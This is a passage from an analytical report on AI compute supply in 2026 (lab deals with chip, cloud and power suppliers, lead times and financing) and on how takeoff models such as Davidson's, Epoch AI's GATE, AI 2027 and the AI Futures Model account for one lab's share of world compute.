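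Most of the other large deals of 2026 involve chips that suppliers had yet to install. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reported one in July. In August, Anthropic reportedly signed a $45 billion contract with the cloud company Nscale (Kobie, *Reports*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with a six-year contract for AMD chips from TensorWave, another cloud company (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* gives the delivery dates for that contract.

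| Developer and supplier | Month of deal | Size | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | April | Up to 5 GW | Nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic, Google and Broadcom | April | 5 GW | From 2027 |
| Anthropic and SpaceX (Colossus 1) | May | Over 300 MW | Within a month |
| Anthropic and AMD | July | Up to 2 GW | First capacity in 2027 |
| Anthropic and Nscale | August | 460 MW | Probably from 2027 |
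| OpenAI and TensorWave | November | 457 MW | First half of 2027 to early 2028 |

Headline totals are therefore a poor guide to what a lab can use soon. Anthropic signed for 14.8 GW in 11 months, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). That is about four times the capacity it expects to have in 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that some of its reserved capacity will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. In August OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). The campus is more than five times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, and a site that large will probably take years to fill.

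Plans also fall through. In August TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 MW at a Texas campus from the developer Fermi, but the companies missed the deadline to close the deal and ended the agreement in the autumn.

Building a data center can be faster than reserving compute if a company already has a site, power and chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that SpaceX installed about 150 MW at Colossus 1 in 122 days and about 210 MW at Colossus 2 in 91 days (Barrientos, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Build More AI Computing Power*). With Blackwell chips, 210 MW provides roughly 250,000 H100 equivalents, about a seventh of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Other builders usually need one to two years for a data center of that size.

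It is harder to estimate how long buying a company would take, because there are few examples. SpaceX acquired an option to buy Cursor, an AI coding company, in a deal that let the two companies share Colossus. But SpaceX supplied the chips, so the deal did not increase its compute. Renting chips from a cloud company would usually be quicker than buying the company, because a buyer would take on contracts with existing customers and competition authorities might spend months reviewing the purchase.

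### Why lead times lengthen

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger clusters take longer to plan and build, which should eventually slow the growth of a lab's compute. It estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. A lab can rent $30 million of GPUs almost at once, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, a lab may also need new power plants, which take two to three years. At around $300 billion, the chip industry would need new factories, which take four to five years.

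These delays slow investment because investors want to see whether one project pays off before they fund a much larger one. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion in mid-2025, and its spending was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Growth at that rate would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times in Epoch AI's analysis would delay it to around 2035.

So far, investors have not waited as long for results as the argument assumes. OpenAI's compute spending is set to triple in 2026, faster than the 2.2-fold trend. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to compute and chip deals through 2045, most of which it can't back out of, before knowing what the earlier contracts will earn. Labs can shorten the sequence by starting several stages at once, though they lose more if demand is lower than expected. Lead times still limit how quickly a new order turns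 into chips. Anthropic plans to double its power in 2027 after a 2.5-fold increase in 2026, which is consistent with a slowdown.

Chip production sets a firm limit on how much compute the world can add in a few months. Upgrading an existing fab takes about two years, since the specialized equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The fast memory in AI chips also comes from fabs, so memory makers probably can't expand much faster. These limits apply to the world's total, so a lab can still raise its share by outbidding others for the available chips.

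Power limits where those chips can run. CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators in September. The supplier had placed those orders about two years earlier, according to Pakistan Times' *Anthropic Reportedly Signs $3.4 Billion Deal to Secure Power*, so Anthropic effectively bought a place in the queue. The same article puts worldwide gas turbine orders above 100 GW and manufacturing capacity at only 60 to 70 GW a year.

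Anthropic is also now willing to use sites as small as 50 MW, because they are quicker to get. It still needs workers, though, and one of its builders in upstate New York had to compete for electricians with the new football stadium in Buffalo and bring some in from other areas at extra cost.

Local opposition could delay new sites further. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, according to *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT that cites CNBC and Ballotpedia. Such delays would make little difference to a takeoff already under way, but they could reduce the compute a lab had when it began.

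### What could arrive within six months

A stock of chips that triples every year grows by 73% in six months. How much the leader's share could rise in that time depends on how many of the new chips it gets. The calculation below assumes that the leader starts with an 11% share and keeps all its existing chips. The last column compares the leader's research pace after six months with what it would have been at a constant share, assuming λ is 0.5.

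| Leader's part of the new chips | Share after six months | Gain in pace from the larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11% | none |
| 15% (OpenAI's recent growth) | 13% | 7% |
| 25% | 17% | 24% |
| 50% | 27% | 58% |
| 100% | 49% | 110% |

If λ is 1, getting half of the new chips would make research 2.5 times as fast instead of 1.6 times. But even a quarter would be hard to get at short notice. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and other large buyers probably do much the same, so most of the chips due within six months are already sold or leased.

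In a takeoff of six months or less, the leader could rent spare compute, outbid some tenants for theirs, and perhaps take over a rival's cluster. A new data center would help only if it was nearly finished. The leader would probably gain more research compute by dropping its customers than from any of these. A lab that splits its compute evenly between research and customers could double its research compute this way within weeks.

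If a takeoff lasted a year or two, many more chips could arrive during it, but the lab would have ordered most of them before it began. Modellers could therefore learn more from a lab's delivery schedule than from its share of compute on the first day. For example, a lab with 11% of world compute and several gigawatts due within the year has better prospects than one with 13% and nothing on order.

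### Whether revenue could buy a larger share

Automated research might pay for its own chips, because better models would bring in more customers, whose money would buy compute for more research. Anthropic's accounts lend this argument some support. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, its revenue rose 3.6-fold, from about $4.7 billion to $16.8 billion, and its compute spending tripled, from about $3.4 billion to $9.9 billion.

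However, Anthropic was already making up for a long delay. Hindustan Times reported that its second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, but its compute costs had only quadrupled. Its compute also grew less than its spending, because it relied heavily on expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter.

Money alone has not ended Anthropic's shortage of compute. Some of its $131 billion was for future contracts, but Anthropic would presumably have used the money to get more working chips if they had been available at a normal price. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, blamed a "huge shortage of the power and labor needed" to meet demand.

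If Anthropic doubled its fleet for six months and paid twice its present rate for the extra chips, they would cost about $40 billion, based on its third-quarter spending. It could afford that without any new revenue. But the price could go much higher. Anthropic's customers paid almost seven times the cost of serving them, and a rival earning that much wouldn't want to give up chips for less than they brought in. At seven times the present rate, the extra chips would cost about $139 billion for the same six months, more than Anthropic had.

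Many users earn far less from their chips than Anthropic does and would sell at a lower price. The leader would buy from them first, and the price would rise as it bought more.

Investors could supply more money before any revenue arrived. Anthropic raised $63 billion of debt in a single week in the autumn. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, proposed selling about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Lenders still see some risk, since Anthropic's bonds were rated one notch below investment grade, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI has less financial room, because it expects to use up another $40 billion of cash in 2027 even if its revenue triples to $105 billion.

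Suppliers that compete with the leader may refuse to sell it compute at any price. CNA reported that Anthropic warned investors that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Other developers would also start bidding for chips if one lab's research visibly accelerated.

A rival could also outbuild the leader. Elon Musk is "highly confident" that SpaceX can build 10 GW of data-center capacity in 2027, nearly three times what Anthropic expects to have in 2026. SemiAnalysis considers this feasible if construction, permits, power and chip supply all go unusually well, and estimates that SpaceX-associated sites have about 3.6 GW under construction. The leader's share would fall if SpaceX kept this capacity for itself, but if SpaceX rented it out, as it did with Colossus 1, the leader could gain more compute from SpaceX than from any data center of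 its own.

The revenue argument also assumes that the lab sells what its research produces. A lab that kept its best model internal and moved chips away from customers would earn less while its research sped up. It could release weaker models that still benefited from the research, but it would need chips to serve them. During a short takeoff, the lab would therefore have to pay for extra compute mostly with cash it already had or with money from investors who believed its claims about its unreleased models.

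## Takeoff models that draw on world compute

Two prominent takeoff models don't represent individual labs. In Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), AI researchers run on up to a fifth of the world's AI compute, nearly twice the largest lab's total compute. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a single planner directs all of the world's AI compute. If one lab with 11% of the world's compute did all the software research in Davidson's model, a year of the model's progress would take about two years if the lab's compute kept growing at its recent rate, and at least three years if its compute stayed fixed.

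### How compute enters Davidson's model

Davidson built the model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could readily automate all of it. ("Readily" means profitably, after no more than a year of adjustments.) He measures the distance in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do:

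**effective compute of the largest run = software level × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run**

**dollars spent on the run = world spending on AI compute × the run's fraction of world compute**

The calculation therefore starts from a world total and takes slices of it. These are Davidson's best guesses for the main quantities.

| Quantity | Best guess |
|---|---|
| "AGI training requirements" (compute to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks) | 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms |
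| "Effective FLOP gap" (how much larger that run is than one for 20% of tasks) | 10,000-fold |
| "Wake up" (when investment starts to rise faster) | AI could readily automate 6% of tasks |
| World spending on AI compute | Doubles about every 3 years |
| Largest training run | Reaches about 10% of world compute |
| AI systems doing software research | Rise to a cap of about 20% of world compute |
| Doublings of software per doubling of cumulative research spending | About 1.25 |

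Hardware research raises the number of operations a dollar buys, which at first also doubles about every three years. Together with growing spending, this increases world compute about 1.6-fold a year before AI speeds anything up. The forecast has turned out too low, since the world's stock of compute has recently tripled each year.

After "wake up", developers put a growing fraction of the world's compute into the largest training run. Davidson says this fraction grows about threefold a year, but his overall growth rates imply closer to twofold.

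Humans do all the software research at first, and their labor grows by about 25% a year after "wake up". AI then takes over a growing share of the tasks. Compute for experiments is a separate input that can limit progress. The 1.25 figure roughly corresponds to λ/β in the growth equation and is near the bottom of the 1.2 to 1.9 range that Ho and Whitfill estimated from publications.

With these best guesses, the takeoff lasts about 5 years, compared with about 12 if AI never helped with research or the wider economy. Davidson also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. These runs gave a median of 2.9 years and a one-in-ten chance of less than 0.8 years.

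### A developer with 30% of the world's compute

Davidson's model limits the largest training run to 10% of the world's compute and AI researchers to 20%, for a total of 30%, not counting experiments. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 11% of the world's compute, and the five leading American labs together had about 38%. The model's total is therefore closer to the five labs' combined share than to OpenAI's.

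A training run on 10% of the world's compute would also take nearly all of the largest lab's compute. GPT-4.5's run cost about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. A lab that had 11% of the world's compute and used the same fraction of it for one run would use about 0.6% of the world's compute, a fifteenth of the 10% that Davidson allows. To get close to 10%, it would have to take chips away from its customers, its experiments and its AI researchers.

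Davidson leaves this pooling implicit. His summary for Open Philanthropy lists the model's notable assumptions, such as omitting data as an input and ignoring delays in deploying AI, but doesn't mention that the model treats all developers as one. Because the model has a single software level, an improvement made anywhere immediately helps every AI researcher in the world. This seems to be a simplification, not a prediction that labs will share their results.

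Davidson does distinguish between labs in his other writing. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his discussion of the model's lessons, considers a lab that holds back its best AI to speed up its own research while other labs serve the wider economy. His *Takeoff speeds report* notes that a faster takeoff leaves less time for progress to spread around the world, so fewer developers are likely to matter. Pooling is therefore least realistic in the model's fastest takeoffs, where a few months' difference also matters most.

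World compute suits part of the model. Automating a fifth of the world's cognitive work requires enough chips to replace workers everywhere, whoever owns them, though Davidson finds that this requirement rarely limits automation. But the model also uses the world total for AI research, which is a problem because one lab may be doing that research in secret.

An online version of the model lets users enter their own inputs, but the quantities Davidson describes are global, so users cannot set a single lab's compute. The closest they could come is to lower his two limits, which would only partly correct for this. A lab with 11% of world compute that used a fifth of its chips to run AI researchers would be giving them 2.2% of world compute. If a user cut the limit on AI researchers from 20% to 2.2% to match, experiments would still run on the whole world's compute. In the growth equation, with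 λ and the weight on experiments both at 0.5, cutting only the AI researchers slows progress 1.7-fold, while cutting both inputs by the same factor slows it threefold.

### The same takeoff at one lab

Davidson fits the software part of his model to past research spending, which he puts at about $20 billion a year. That is four times what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, so the figure must cover the whole field. For one lab, the pace of software progress is therefore multiplied by s^λ. Davidson calls his version of λ a "stepping on toes" parameter.

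The stage that depends most on software comes after AI can do every cognitive task. Davidson expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all of these tasks, to follow in less than a year. His main reason is that AI would multiply software research effort more than tenfold. For a pooled forecast of exactly one year, the table shows how long a lab with 11% of the compute would need to make the same software progress. In the last column, the world's compute triples every year in the pooled forecast, while the lab's compute quadruples.

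| λ | Compute stays fixed | Compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 months | 23 months |
| 0.7 | 56 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 109 months | 27 months |

If compute keeps growing, λ has little effect. A lab that quadruples its compute every year matches the world's initial total after 19 months, so even a very slow start can't delay it for long. But a short takeoff gives the lab less time to catch up. If the pooled forecast were three months, the lab would need 8 to 13 months with growing compute, or 9 to 27 with fixed compute.

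Davidson's tenfold increase in effort would also add much less if only one lab had it. As in the earlier example, a lab that did 11% of the world's research and then worked alone with ten times the effort would make progress barely faster than the whole field does today. It would need a much larger increase to cause a takeoff, though estimates of how many AI researchers one lab could run suggest that it might get one.

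This shortcut leaves out other labs' discoveries, which would still reach the lab to some extent and make the slowdown smaller. It also leaves out that the lab's largest training run would probably be smaller than the one in the model. A lab would need about three years to make up for a run a fifteenth as large, at the pace Davidson expects without help from AI. If the lab always used the same fraction of the world's compute for its largest run, the smaller run would delay the takeoff without making it longer.

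The s^λ rule also doesn't cover hardware or spending, which account for about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute before AI starts to help, so multiplying Davidson's whole five-year takeoff by three would be wrong. If human researchers kept sharing their results and only the research done by AI took place inside one lab, takeoff should take between his 5 years with automation and his 12 years without it.

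Takeoffs of less than a year need a separate correction because, according to Davidson, they depend heavily on developers using a larger fraction of the world's chips for training. The leading lab's share has recently grown by only about a third per year, so nearly all of the increase would have to come from chips the lab already had. By stopping most of its other work, a lab could make its largest training run about 15 times as big, but only once, and it would have few chips left for AI researchers.

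Some of the model's inputs are also out of date, and correcting them would make the predicted takeoff faster. In Davidson's model, software improves by 31% a year after "wake up", doubling every 2.2 years, and he calls his starting assumption conservative. Language models have recently become about three times as efficient each year, by Ho and Whitfill's figures. As a continuous growth rate, that is 3.5 times Davidson's, so the correction is slightly larger than the threefold slowdown for one firm's share at a λ of 0.5. The two errors happen to roughly offset each other, so correcting only one would make the forecast worse.

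### A planner with all the world's chips

Epoch AI's *GATE* explicitly pools the world's compute under a "benevolent social planner", who decides how much the world economy consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time. Epoch AI says it used a planner to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures".

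The planner owns a stock of compute that grows with investment and loses about 30% a year to wear and obsolescence. Epoch AI assumes that the cost of expanding the stock rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment. Better software increases what the whole stock can do, while better hardware affects only new chips.

All of this effective compute goes either to training or to running "digital workers" in the economy, with no preset split between them. All the training adds to one ever-larger model, so the largest training run includes every chip in the world used for training. If the planner split the world's compute evenly, the largest run would use 50% of it, about 80 times the 0.6% estimated above for a lab like OpenAI. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 80 is almost half of Davidson's 10,000-fold gap, a concept Epoch AI borrows for its own model. Experiments don't use any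 of the compute stock, which leaves more for training.

Software research in *GATE* depends on money:

**growth rate of software = θ · S^(−φ) · I^λ**

This is the earlier growth equation with money as the research input. S is the software level, I is the amount society spends on software research, and θ and φ replace δ and β. Epoch AI adds a further slowdown as software approaches its limits. The equation doesn't distinguish research by people from research by AI systems. Epoch AI chose total spending partly to avoid tracking the two separately, and argues that spending becomes a better measure as AI replaces human researchers.

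As a result, better AI speeds up software research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on that research. With spending fixed and φ positive, software progress slows down no matter how capable AI becomes. A takeoff driven by AI researchers inside one company therefore can't happen in this model. A correction for one firm would need to use its share of the world's research spending, because its share of the chips doesn't appear in the software equation.

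A planner counts everything society gains from research, but a company earns only part of that gain and so has less reason to invest. Epoch AI warns that this difference could give its model a "substantial upward bias". To address this, an optional setting called the "R&D wedge" (ξ) makes the planner expect each dollar of research spending to have the effect of only 1/ξ dollars, so it invests less.

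The wedge changes only the growth the planner expects. Research spending still has its full effect, and everyone still benefits from every result at once. A user can therefore make the world invest less in research, but can't give one company its own chips or secrets. The wedge does closely resemble a correction for one firm, because it multiplies expected growth by ξ^(−λ), which equals s^λ if ξ is 1/s, where s is the firm's share. A wedge of 9 then corresponds to a share of 11%. (The derivative printed in the paper seems to be missing a factor of 1/ξ. Without that factor, a larger wedge would make research look *more* rewarding whenever λ is below 1.)

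Competition could also lead labs to invest more than a planner would, partly in training similar models in parallel. The wedge doesn't account for this. Epoch AI left models of particular market structures to later work.

### When the world total is the right one

World totals suit MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) much better. They ask whether AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, across medicine, engineering and every other field. For that purpose, an AI system studying proteins at a university counts as much as one improving algorithms at OpenAI. They define AI research effort as the work of all active AI systems, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work.

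They estimate that this effort could grow at least 25-fold a year. The compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the compute available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. They base the 2.5-fold figure mainly on the world's stock of Nvidia chips, which has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The effort would grow 25-fold a year at any lab whose share of the world's compute stayed constant, and 40-fold a year at a lab whose compute quadrupled each year.

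The estimate assumes that the world's chips run models close to the best available. If the leading lab kept its best model to itself, everyone else's chips would run weaker models, and total research effort would grow more slowly than the leader's progress suggested.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a faster scenario in which AI improves its own software. Algorithms become a billion times more efficient over ten years in this scenario, compared with a thousand times in their moderate one. They put the chance that such progress would accelerate at roughly even, based on Forethought's work on the returns to research. That estimate doesn't depend on the world's stock of chips, so counting all of them doesn't exaggerate it.

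## Takeoff models that follow one leading developer

The AI 2027 scenario and its successor, the AI Futures Model, base a takeoff on one company's compute rather than the world's total. The compute forecast behind AI 2027 came within about 10% of what the leading lab probably had at the end of 2025, though it greatly underestimated the share used for customers. The AI Futures Model adds growth in the leader's compute but leaves out research at other labs.

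### A forecast of the leader's share

Romeo Dean wrote the compute forecast for AI 2027 in April 2025. He estimates how fast the world's AI compute grows and how fast the leader's share of it grows, then multiplies the two:

**2.25 (world compute) × 1.5 (leader's share) ≈ 3.4 times a year**

The leader starts with about 5% of the world's 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and reaches 15% to 20% of 100 million three years later. Its own compute grows from 460,000 H100e to between 15 and 20 million. The 1.5-fold annual growth in its share is a rounded figure, since reaching 15% requires 1.44-fold growth a year and reaching 20% requires nearly 1.6-fold.

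Dean has better evidence for the growth of world compute than for the leading developer's share of it. He expects chips to improve 1.35-fold a year, as they have in the past, and manufacturers to make 1.65 times as many each year. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, limit production. The supply of processors is not a limit yet, because in 2023 AI chips took at most 3% of the capacity of the two processes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for them. It would become a limit after 2027, and Dean expects growth in production to fall to about 1.25-fold a year.

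To project the leader's share of world compute, Dean assumes that rising revenue will persuade investors to build much more computing capacity for the leading labs. Google's AI lab gains mostly because Google reallocates its own chips. Google's share of the world's chips falls from 21% to 18%, but the fraction it devotes to advanced AI development rises from 30% to 90%, which raises the lab's share of world compute from 6% to 16%. Dean uses OpenAI as the leader for illustration and notes that the projection could describe any of the top one to three companies.

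He also projects how the leader divides its compute, and calls this projection a best guess and not an informed forecast. The last column covers the version of the scenario in which the company keeps racing.

| Use of the leader's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 15 million |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
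| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Internal AI labor | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Monitoring of AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

By late 2027 the leading developer would be using 83% of its compute for research, or 12% to 17% of the world's total compute. OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025 was about 5.5% of the world's total.

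Compute for experiments grows most, from 10,000 H100e to more than 5 million. Dean keeps AI labor at 6% because more AI researchers would have too little compute to test their ideas. Even so, his 600,000 AI researchers would have only about 9 H100e each for experiments. OpenAI's staff had close to that much per person in 2024, if there were about 1,000 of them, as he assumes in a rough check. But the AI researchers would think roughly 40 times as fast, so they would have about a fortieth as much compute per hour of thought.

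In the growth equation, giving experiments nearly six times as much compute as AI labor gets is the best split only if experiments have a weight of about 0.85. With that weight, even the highest publication-based estimate of returns to research would fall to about 0.3, and progress would fade. AI 2027 still has a fast takeoff because its AI researchers get much better at choosing experiments, a skill the equation doesn't separate from the amount of labor.

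### The forecast against the outcome

The later estimates below come mainly from Epoch AI, and the leader is OpenAI.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 6.7 million |
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| Leader's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million |
| Leader's share of that total | 9% | 8.7% |
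| Leader's compute spending in 2025 | $12.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute Google added in 2025 | 2.2 million H100e | about 3.6 million |
| Compute xAI added in 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | about 0.4 million |

Dean's forecast of the world total was nearly right because two errors offset each other. Dean started from too high a figure for 2024 and expected the stock to slightly more than double in 2025, but it tripled. If the error in the growth rate continues, it will soon outweigh the error in the starting point.

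The 1.6 million in the table is 9% of 18 million H100e. The 9% is Dean's figure for a training run from July 2025 to February 2026, not for December exactly. Multiplying 460,000 by 3.4 gives almost the same answer. Dean's forecasts for individual companies were much less accurate. xAI added only about a third of the compute he expected, and Google added over 60% more than he expected.

Dean calculates the leading developer's share as a fraction of all the chips manufacturers had made, less a few old ones, so his figure should be compared with OpenAI's 8.7% of chips sold. The 11% used in most of this report counts only chips in operation. Dean's H100e also differs slightly from Epoch AI's, which compares chips by their 8-bit speed. He uses total processing performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The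 two units agree for chips that double their speed when they switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. A chip without 8-bit arithmetic counts for about twice as much in Dean's unit, which could explain a little of his high figure for 2024.

The budget is harder to check because Dean and Epoch AI categorize compute differently. Dean put training runs at 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and experiments at 4%, while Epoch AI later put final training runs at 7% and experiments and other research at 66%. Dean's training category includes attempts at next-generation models and all reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI's covers only the final runs behind models OpenAI released or announced. If we count everything except customers and monitoring as research, Dean's research share for 2024 is 65%, not far from Epoch AI's 74%.

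His forecast of the leader's research compute in 2025 was about a quarter above OpenAI's 870,000 H100e, even though his forecast of total compute was slightly too low. He expected 68% of the leader's compute to go to research, but OpenAI spent only about half of its budget on research.

The low starting figure for experiments also affects the takeoff. If OpenAI was already giving experiments a third of its compute in 2024, a rise to 35% would add almost nothing, and experiment compute would grow about 60-fold by late 2027 instead of 525-fold. With λ and the weight on experiments both at 0.5, research at the end of 2027 would be about 1.7 times slower than the budget implies.

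Since 2025 the leading developers have been getting chips faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that outside forecasts of power capacity suggest OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would roughly quadruple again in 2026, compared with the 3.4-fold growth Dean assumed. OpenAI's planned compute spending of $50 billion for the year is well above the $30 billion he budgeted.

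Dean expects the leader to use about 10 GW at the end of 2027, a little less than OpenAI's plans imply. If those plans give OpenAI about 20 million H100e, it will be at the top of his range. But that would be a fifth of the world's chips only if the world total were near 100 million. By Dean's way of counting, OpenAI's share would be about 15% if the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year from 2025, and only 11% if it keeps tripling. He may be right about the leader's chips but wrong about its share. The number of chips matters more for estimating how many AI researchers one lab could run.

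### A takeoff on fixed compute

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of AI 2027, makes little use of these figures. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the lab's training compute then stops growing. It estimates how long human researchers would need to reach each later milestone on fixed hardware, and how much AI would speed them up.

| Milestone | Median date | Time humans would need to reach the next one | Speed-up from AI |
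|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | April 2028 | | 2,000 times |

The speed-up grows smoothly between milestones, so the research that would take humans 19 years takes about four months. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

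Kokotajlo and Lifland take two numbers from the compute forecast. They assume the leader has about 10 million H100e in 2027 and uses 5% of this compute for AI labor, which they think would run 200,000 copies of an AI researcher. These copies could do as much work as 50,000 agents that are each 30 times as fast as the best humans.

But the size of this workforce doesn't determine the 25-fold speed-up. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher is a system efficient enough that the lab can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each 30 times as fast, on 5% of its compute. A lab with fewer chips would need more efficient models to meet this definition, so it would meet it later, but the forecast would then give it the same 25-fold speed-up. If the lab had all 100 million of the world's H100e, it could run 2 million copies, but the speed-up would still be 25-fold. In this forecast,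 compute affects when the takeoff starts much more than how fast it goes.

The 25 comes mainly from surveys of AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined every researcher at the lab working 30 times as fast, which would leave a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. They asked a few AI safety researchers how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% makes the lab about 7 times as fast. (Their formula gives 26%, or nearly 8 times.) They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one. They roughly halved the result, since copies of one AI would share blind spots, and got 26. Another survey gave 24.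 A list of the separate ways AI could help gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

The survey answers also give a rough estimate of how much a small share of compute slows a lab down. If a tenth of the compute allows 40% of the pace, a lab with 11% of the world's experiment compute would be about 2.4 times slower than one with all of it. With the original median of 60%, it would be only 1.6 times slower. The growth equation with λ at 0.6 gave 1.9, which is between the two, although the survey figures cover experiments alone. Six people answered that survey question, and they were guessing, so the agreement is only mildly encouraging.

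Holding compute fixed is inconsistent with Dean's forecast. In that forecast, the leader's compute more than doubles during 2027 and experiments get a larger share of it, so experiment compute grows more than fivefold between the first quarter and the last. By the same survey-based rule, that growth would nearly double the pace of research by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland list growth in training and experiment compute among the important things they didn't have time to model.

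### One lab's inputs in the AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues included that growth in their next model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model starts from the leading AI project's compute and human workforce, and it covers both the years before AI automates research and the takeoff that follows.

Thomas Kwa of METR summarized the equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement with readers' discussion. The lab divides its compute in fixed percentages among training, experiments and AI coders. Coding labor and experiment compute then combine into experiment throughput, which measures how much useful experimenting the lab gets done:

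**X = [α · (E^0.65)^ρ + (1−α) · (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155**

E is experiment compute and L is human and AI coding labor. The exponents mean that each has diminishing returns. Because ρ is negative, research again has a maximum speed, with a 90% interval in the model of 2 to 201 times the starting pace.

Throughput is then multiplied by research taste (T), the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them:

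**dA/dt = A^(1−β) · T · X**

In the median case, each doubling of the lab's effective training compute improves taste by about 19%, but each doubling of the software makes further progress about 24% harder. Ideas therefore get harder to find slightly faster than taste improves, and if only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, taste improves fast enough that each doubling takes less time than the last.

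In this model, a lab's share of compute affects its research speed in two ways. Suppose a lab with 11% of the world's compute and a pooled developer have the same software and have both automated all their coding. The exponents of 0.5 and 0.65 make the lab's throughput 3 to 4.2 times lower. The pooled developer can also train its models with nine times as much compute, which in the median case makes their taste 1.7 times better. Together, these make the lab's research about five to seven times slower. The simpler growth equation gave a factor of three with λ at 0.5, since it leaves out the effect of bigger training runs on the researchers.

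Because the percentages are fixed, the lab can't respond to a takeoff by moving chips from customers or training to experiments. A commenter suggested that the model should divide compute optimally instead. One of the modellers replied that this would complicate the equations, but agreed that an extra chip should be as useful for AI labor as for experiments, and bet that it isn't in the current model. If that's right, a lab that could move its chips would progress faster than the model predicts.

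### Growth in the leader's compute

More chips help a lab run experiments and improve its AI researchers' taste, so moderate growth in compute can keep a takeoff going. In the median case, a thousandfold improvement in software slows research by about 37% if only research taste improves with it. Less than a doubling of the lab's compute would offset this. The AI Futures Project says its new model gives fewer very fast and very slow takeoffs than the old one because the new model includes compute growth. Even when AI researchers can't sustain the acceleration alone, the lab often reaches superintelligence a few years later because it gets more chips.

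OpenAI's compute has recently quadrupled each year, but the modellers expect the leader's compute growth to slow. Kwa's simplified version of their model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), approximates their compute path after 2030 with annual growth that falls steadily from twofold to 1.25-fold by 2058.

Growth in the world's compute could slow sooner. The Europe 2031 scenario expects it to fall to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The scenario cites forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, and its compute forecast draws heavily on AI 2027's. If the leader kept doubling its compute every year while the world's grew by a quarter, its share would rise 1.6-fold a year, and a leader with 20% would have 82% after three years. The equations, as Kwa summarizes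 them, contain no world total, so they don't prevent this. A user who enters fast compute growth for the leader should check it against a separate forecast of the world's chips.

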